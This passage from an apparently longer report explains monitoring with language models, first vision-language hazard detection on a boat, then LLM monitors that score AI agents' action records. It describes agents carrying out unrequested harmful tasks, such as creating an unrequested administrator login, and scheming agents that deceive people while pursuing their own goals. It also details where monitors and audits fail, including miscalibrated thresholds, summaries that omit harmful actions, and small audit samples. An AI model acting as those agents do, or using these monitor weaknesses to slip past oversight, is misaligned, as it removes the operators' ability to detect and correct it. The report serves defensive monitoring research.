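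These benefits disappear if the model makes the same mistake every time. If it mistakes a reflection for a fire, it will raise a false alarm at every check, and if it mistakes a diver's flag for a buoy, it will never raise the alarm. GPT-4.1 seems to have made errors of this kind in the harbour test. Its average score on the flag scenes was 0.53, with a 95% interval of ±0.016, so it did about equally badly on all ten, and a majority vote would probably have changed little.

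Brusnicki and colleagues set the model's temperature, which controls random variation in its answers, to zero. This ensures at most that the same image gets the same answer, but the camera on a moving boat hardly ever records the same image twice. A small change in light or angle could still make an alarm switch on and off while the hazard remained in place.

### Confidence as an anomaly score

A yes-or-no verdict has no threshold to adjust, so an operator who wants fewer false alarms might also ask the model for a confidence score. Semantic Lookout already requests one between 0 and 1, but Christensen and colleagues report no results based on it.

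This confidence would be a poor anomaly score because the instructions do not define what it refers to. A model that mistook the diver's flag for a buoy could report 95% confidence in its decision to pass close by. Asking for the probability that the scene contains a hazard would be better.

Whether such a probability is well calibrated depends on how common hazards are. In the balanced road test, 82% of the scenes that Gemini called anomalous with SAVANT were anomalous, so a stated probability of 82% would have been about right. On a road where one scene in 10,000 was anomalous, 82% would be far too high, because only about 1 in 2,200 alarms would be correct.

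An operator could instead use the number only to rank scenes, comparing it with the model's answers on ordinary scenes, as conformal prediction does with forecast errors. This works only if the model uses enough different values. Suppose it answers 0.1 for 900 of 1,000 ordinary scenes, 0.3 for 60 and 0.9 for 40. Raising an alarm at 0.9 or above gives a false-alarm rate of 4%. Any higher threshold would remove those false alarms, but the monitor would also miss every real hazard the model rated 0.9.

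The boat's fast check avoids this problem because its embedding distance varies continuously, but it still depends on a model's description of the scene. If GPT-4o's sentence mentions a buoy and leaves out the flag, the fast check will probably classify the scene as ordinary and never call the slow model, which might have recognised the flag.

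## Language models monitoring AI agents in tasks they were not tuned on

The vision-language models on the boat often failed because they misread the image. A monitor for an AI agent has an easier input, because the agent's actions are already text. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks with tools, such as a command line or an email account. Its record contains the user's request, each action and its result, and sometimes the agent's written reasoning. A second language model reads the record and scores how likely it is that the agent did something harmful or unauthorised.

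For example, a user asks an agent to add storage to a company's cloud account. According to the record, the agent added the storage and also created an administrator login that nobody had requested. Both actions are routine in cloud work, so the monitor has to compare what the agent did with what the user wanted.

The operator describes the forbidden behaviour in a prompt, the written instructions that the monitor receives with each record. A new site can therefore supply written rules, whereas a pump monitor needs recordings. This helps only if the model applies the rules correctly to records unlike any it was tuned on.

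Language models are now commonly used to review an AI agent's actions, its reasoning or both, according to Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). A detection can trigger an automatic safeguard or human review, as AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains, but the limits of many monitoring techniques are still poorly understood. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers of monitoring for the company's internal agents: activation probes (small detectors that read a model's internal values), a model that reviews records, an agent that investigates, and an automated investigation. People then respond to what these layers find.

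### Training on one kind of harm and testing on another

Most monitors of AI agents are general-purpose models that are prompted to do the job without special training. In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, Martin and Roger (2026) tested whether training a model on one classification task makes it better at others. They used the 8, 32 and 235 billion parameter versions of Qwen3, an open-weight language model.

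The model reads a record and a prompt, and must answer 1 if the record matches the description in the prompt and 0 if it does not. The anomaly score comes from the probabilities of the two digits:

score = P(1) / (P(0) + P(1))

If the model gives 1 a probability of 0.06 and 0 a probability of 0.90, the score is 0.06/0.96, or about 0.06. The model is trained only to make the correct digit more likely, so it gets no examples of how to reason about a record.

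| What the model has to recognise | Data | Use |
|---|---|---|
| A user seeking help with cyber harm | 50,000 artificial conversations | Training |
| A user seeking help with chemical harm | 50,000 artificial conversations | Training |
| A positive film review | 25,000 reviews | Training, as an unrelated task |
| An agent doing something dangerous that nobody requested | 4,000 agent records from four environments | Two environments for training, two for testing |
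| A hidden mathematics problem in a model's reasoning about biology | 1,500 pieces of reasoning | Testing |

Training on cyber harm alone improved performance on the held-out agent records 75% as much as training on other agent records did. For example, if the untrained model had an AUROC of 0.80 and training on agent records raised it to 0.92, training on cyber harm would raise it to 0.89. Neither model had seen the two test environments during training, so both improvements measure transfer to new environments.

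Of the other tasks, cyber harm was the most similar to the agent records and transferred best, while some training sets did not help. The cyber collection was also more than ten times as large as the agent collection, so one conversation from a related field probably helps much less than one agent record.

Martin and Roger chose the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, by how well it worked on the agent test set after training on agent records. This favours direct training, so the 75% may be a slight underestimate. The metric is a larger source of uncertainty. Martin and Roger reported the agent results as ordinary AUROC, which averages over all false-alarm rates, but for the cyber task they included only rates between 0.1% and 10%, the range they consider relevant in use. The 75% may therefore not apply to a monitor that must rarely raise false alarms.

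The results on the hidden mathematics problems are harder to interpret because training on film reviews did surprisingly well, even though learning to tell whether a critic liked a film should not help a model find mathematics in an answer about biology. Martin and Roger attribute the gain partly to the untrained model's extremely poor calibration on these data. But AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so raising every score by the same amount does not change it. Practice at answering with a single digit may also have improved the order, whatever the subject of the training. If so, some of the gain from cyber training could also be a general effect of practice.

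An operator with a few local records can combine them with data from elsewhere. In tests on the smallest model, results on the agent records kept improving as Martin and Roger added cyber conversations, even when there were 14 conversations for every agent record. Each example kept the prompt for its own task, which may have prevented the model from learning to detect only cyber harm despite the imbalance.

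### Effects on reasoning and summaries

Training on single digits also improved the model's answers when it reasoned first. After training on cyber harm, the smallest model's AUROC with reasoning rose from 0.84 to 0.94. Classification training made the reasoning more consistent too. Across eight runs on the same record, the untrained version detected an unrequested task only occasionally, while the trained version detected it nearly every time.

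Some monitoring systems first have a model summarise long records. If the summary leaves out a harmful action, later checks of the summary cannot find it. Training on agent records made summaries include harmful actions more often. Training on cyber harm did not increase how often summaries included these actions, but it made summaries more likely to describe them as suspicious.

Martin and Roger also tried training the model without correct answers. They had it label the records using its slower reasoning mode, then trained it on those labels to give single-digit answers, and repeated the cycle five times. This worked nearly as well as training on the true labels. The method could suit a new site, which has plenty of records but nobody to label them.

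It would probably work less well on ordinary traffic, where harm is rare. Most of the records the model labelled harmful would probably be safe, so further training would mostly reinforce its false alarms.

### When the model stops following the prompt

Training a model to detect cyber harm also led it to flag requests about chemical harm and misinformation, although its prompt asked only about cyberattacks. Martin and Roger call this overflowing. It would be less of a problem for a company that wanted to catch all of these harms than for one that sent each kind to a different team.

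The trained model also showed a failure that the researchers call sticking. When it was given conversations like those in its training data but asked "is the user French?" instead of the original question, it kept answering yes to harmful conversations, although it would have answered correctly before training.

Sticking, in which a trained monitor keeps applying its old rule, occurs when the rule changes but the records stay similar. The agent records differed enough from the cyber conversations to avoid it. A trained monitor may therefore follow its prompt better at a new site than at its old site after the policy there changes. For example, a company might train a monitor to flag every file deletion by its coding agents, then decide to permit deletions in a test folder. The new records will look almost the same as the old ones, so the monitor may continue to flag those deletions.

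General benchmarks did not reveal this. On IFEval, which tests how well models follow instructions, the smallest model scored 0.854 before training on cyber harm and 0.856 after it. Its score on MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge and reasoning, also stayed the same. An operator who changes a rule would have to test the monitor on local records that the old and new rules classify differently.

Further training on general instructions largely removed both failures and made the model only slightly worse at classification. The order of training mattered in an experiment that used 3,000 agent records, each contributing a single digit, and 200,000 general examples totaling about 800 million tokens. When Martin and Roger shuffled the two together, the general examples overwhelmed the classification training. Most of the benefit of classification training survived when they did it first, and it lasted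 much better in the largest model than in the smallest.

The evidence comes almost entirely from one family of models. In preliminary tests on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which always reasons before it answers, the gains with reasoning were small and inconsistent.

### Choosing a prompt with artificial records

An operator who cannot train the model can still look for a better prompt. Comparing prompts requires records with known correct labels, but real records of agents doing serious harm are scarce. In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026) therefore used artificial records to choose prompts, then tested them in more realistic settings. The monitors were meant to detect scheming, in which an agent deceives people while pursuing its own goal.

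The artificial set had 2,000 records. For half of them, one language model wrote the whole record. For the rest, one model played the agent while another made up the results of its actions. The test set had 7,500 records from five environments in which agents ran real commands on isolated computers. Half of these agents had received a harmful second task, and a program confirmed that they had completed it. Martin and Roger took their agent records from the test set.

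About 49% of the agents that received a harmful task did not complete it, and Storf and colleagues left those runs out. An operator would want to catch failed attempts too, but the test does not measure how well the monitors would do so.

Each monitor read the requests, actions and results, but not the agent's reasoning, and gave a suspicion score from 1 to 10. The main measure was the average recall over false-alarm rates from 0 to 20%. Random guessing gets 0.1 and a perfect monitor gets 1.

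Storf and colleagues first tried 15 prompts with each of three models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. The combination of prompt and model that did best on the records written by one model scored 0.866 on the realistic test, and the one that did best on the records with two models scored 0.853.

To test whether the ranking of prompts held up, they compared the worst, middle and best prompts with Claude as the monitor. With the records written by one model, the order stayed the same on the realistic test. With the other artificial set, the worst prompt still came last, but the best fell below the middle one, though the difference was within the uncertainty. Artificial records therefore seem good enough to eliminate poor prompts but less reliable for choosing between good ones.

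More elaborate tuning added little. Storf and colleagues revised prompts by hand after studying the errors, and had software rewrite them. Revising a minimal prompt improved the results on the realistic test. Revising the best of the 15 prompts mostly made no significant difference or made the results worse, because the prompts increasingly fitted quirks of the artificial records. The exception was revision by hand using the records written by one model, which gave a significant improvement.

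Training the monitor's weights did not overcome this limit either. For Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, choosing the best of the 15 prompts raised the score by 0.19 over a basic prompt. Fine-tuning on all 2,000 artificial records gave no further significant gain on about 6,700 test records. Martin and Roger found clearer benefits from training, but they used one fixed prompt for each task, so a search for better prompts might have produced part of that gain.

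Storf and colleagues also chose and revised a prompt using 1,000 records from the realistic environments, kept separate from the test. Similar local data improved many of the monitors for machines and roads, but here the score was 0.81 (95% interval 0.79 to 0.83), no better than the scores from artificial records. The artificial records' lack of realism therefore cannot be the only cause of the limit. The experiment is weaker evidence about the value of local data in general, because it covered only some of the environments and used the data for little more than choosing a prompt.

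A score of 0.86 also doesn't show how the monitor would perform at a practical threshold. A monitor could score 0.86 while catching no harmful records at false-alarm rates below 1% and 90.5% of them at every higher rate. Many operators would need a rate below 1%, because at 5,000 tasks a day, a 1% rate means 50 false alarms a day.

### A threshold carried to another environment

A monitor can rank records equally well in two environments and still need a different threshold in each. Ranking depends on how the scores of harmful and safe records compare within one environment, while the false-alarm rate at a given threshold depends on how high the safe records score. Safe records may score higher when agents do work that looks more suspicious.

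Martin and Roger give some evidence that score levels are unstable. In their tests on agent records and hidden mathematics problems, the untrained model was poorly calibrated. Training generally separated safe records from harmful ones more clearly and balanced the scores better between the two answers. It also slightly raised the scores the model gave to safe records after reasoning, but these stayed well below the threshold of 50 out of 100. An operator who retrains a monitor and keeps the old threshold may therefore get a different false-alarm rate.

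They did not measure how often a threshold chosen on one dataset raises false alarms on another, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose a company's agents perform 5,000 office tasks and 5,000 server tasks a day. The monitor's score is the log-odds, log(P(1)/P(0)), which is zero when both answers are equally likely. Safe office records average −4. Safe server records average −3, because agents that manage servers often change permissions and delete files. For both kinds of task, harmful records average 4 points higher than safe ones, and the scores in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

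| Department | Threshold | False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Harmful records caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | −0.91, set on office records | 0.1% | 5 | 82% |
| Servers | −0.91, set on office records | 1.8% | 92 | 97% |
| Servers | 0.09, set on server records | 0.1% | 5 | 82% |
| Office | 0.09, set on server records | 0.002% | 0.1 | 46% |

The AUROC is 0.998 in both departments, so it does not reveal the problem. If the company applies the office threshold to the servers, people will notice the flood of false alarms. Applying the server threshold to the office is more dangerous, because the monitor then raises very few alarms, which the company may take as good news, and misses more than half of the harmful records.

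The company can correct the threshold with safe records from each department, using the conformal method described for forecast errors. As with the confidence scores on the boat, this works only if the scores take enough different values. The log-odds can take almost any value, but a suspicion score from 1 to 10 allows only ten thresholds.

The correction also needs many safe records. Storf and colleagues' test set contains 3,750, so a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would raise about four false alarms. Four false alarms are consistent with a true rate from 0.03% to 0.27%, and separate estimates for the five environments would be much less certain.

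A change of agent can have the same effect as a change of department. In an OpenAI simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Fewer flags mean better behaviour only if the flagging worked equally well on both models. If Astra's records tend to score lower for a harmless reason, such as a different coding style, flags could fall without any change in behaviour. OpenAI's other alignment tests also favour Astra, which makes a real improvement more likely.

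### Replaying past incidents

The most direct evidence about a monitor comes from the traffic it watches. OpenAI says it evaluates its monitoring partly through tests on recorded incidents and audits of current internal traffic.

To replay an incident, an operator gives the stored record to the monitor, with the prompt and threshold now in use, and checks whether it raises an alarm. The operator can also cut the record off after each action to find out how early the alarm would have come, because an alarm that needs the agent's final message comes too late to stop the agent.

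The replay should include every layer between the record and the person who responds. If the first layer catches 90% of incidents and the second passes on 80% of those, only 72% reach a person. Testing only the first layer would greatly overstate how many incidents reach someone who can respond.

Replaying past incidents through a monitor usually overstates the share it catches, because the operator can only replay incidents that somebody discovered. Suppose agents caused 40 incidents in a year. The monitor caught 18, users reported 2 more, and nobody noticed the other 20. A replay of the 20 known incidents would show the monitor catching 90%, although it caught only 45% of all 40. The 2 reported incidents are the most informative, because users found them without the monitor. The test should exclude incidents used to write or tune the monitor's prompt.

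### Auditing the records that raised no alarm

An operator can look for unnoticed incidents by having people review a random sample of the records that the monitor did not flag. Suppose agents complete 100,000 tasks in a month. The monitor flags 400, and reviewers find that 8 of these were harmful. They then read 1,000 of the other 99,600 records and find nothing wrong.

This result is weak evidence that the monitor missed few harmful records. If 0.3% of the unflagged records were harmful, a sample of 1,000 would still contain none about 5% of the time. The audit therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the monitor missed no more than about 298 harmful records. It caught 8, so its recall could be as low as 8/306, or 2.6%.

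To show that the recall was at least 80%, the company would have to rule out more than two missed records. If there were three, a random sample would have to include 63% of all unflagged records to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. At ten minutes a record, that would take about 10,500 hours, compared with 167 hours for a sample of 1,000 records.

A random audit is therefore good at revealing a monitor that misses many harmful records, but when harm is rare, it cannot prove that a monitor misses almost none. If 2% of the unflagged records were harmful, perhaps because a new kind of task had confused the monitor, a sample of 1,000 would contain about 20 harmful records. Drawing a separate sample for each kind of task would help reveal a failure confined to one department's tasks.

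The company can find more misses for the same effort by concentrating on records that scored just below the threshold. Suppose reviewers read 500 of the 2,000 highest-scoring unflagged records and find 3 harmful ones. They have read a quarter of that group, so the monitor probably missed about 12 there. If they read another 500 from the remaining 97,600 and find none, the monitor could still have missed up to 583 among those low-scoring records. The company should keep part of its sample random, because a monitor that misinterprets a harmful action may give it the lowest possible score.

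All these calculations assume that the reviewers recognise the harmful records they read. If they overlook half of them, the true number of misses could be twice as high. Using another language model as the reviewer would allow larger samples, but it may overlook the same things as the monitor. When Storf and colleagues filtered their artificial records, they told the filter which harmful task the agent had received, because a filter with the same information as the monitor would have discarded the cases that both failed to recognise. An operator does not know what an agent was secretly trying to do, but can give reviewers information that the monitor lacks, such as server logs or an explanation from the person who requested the task.
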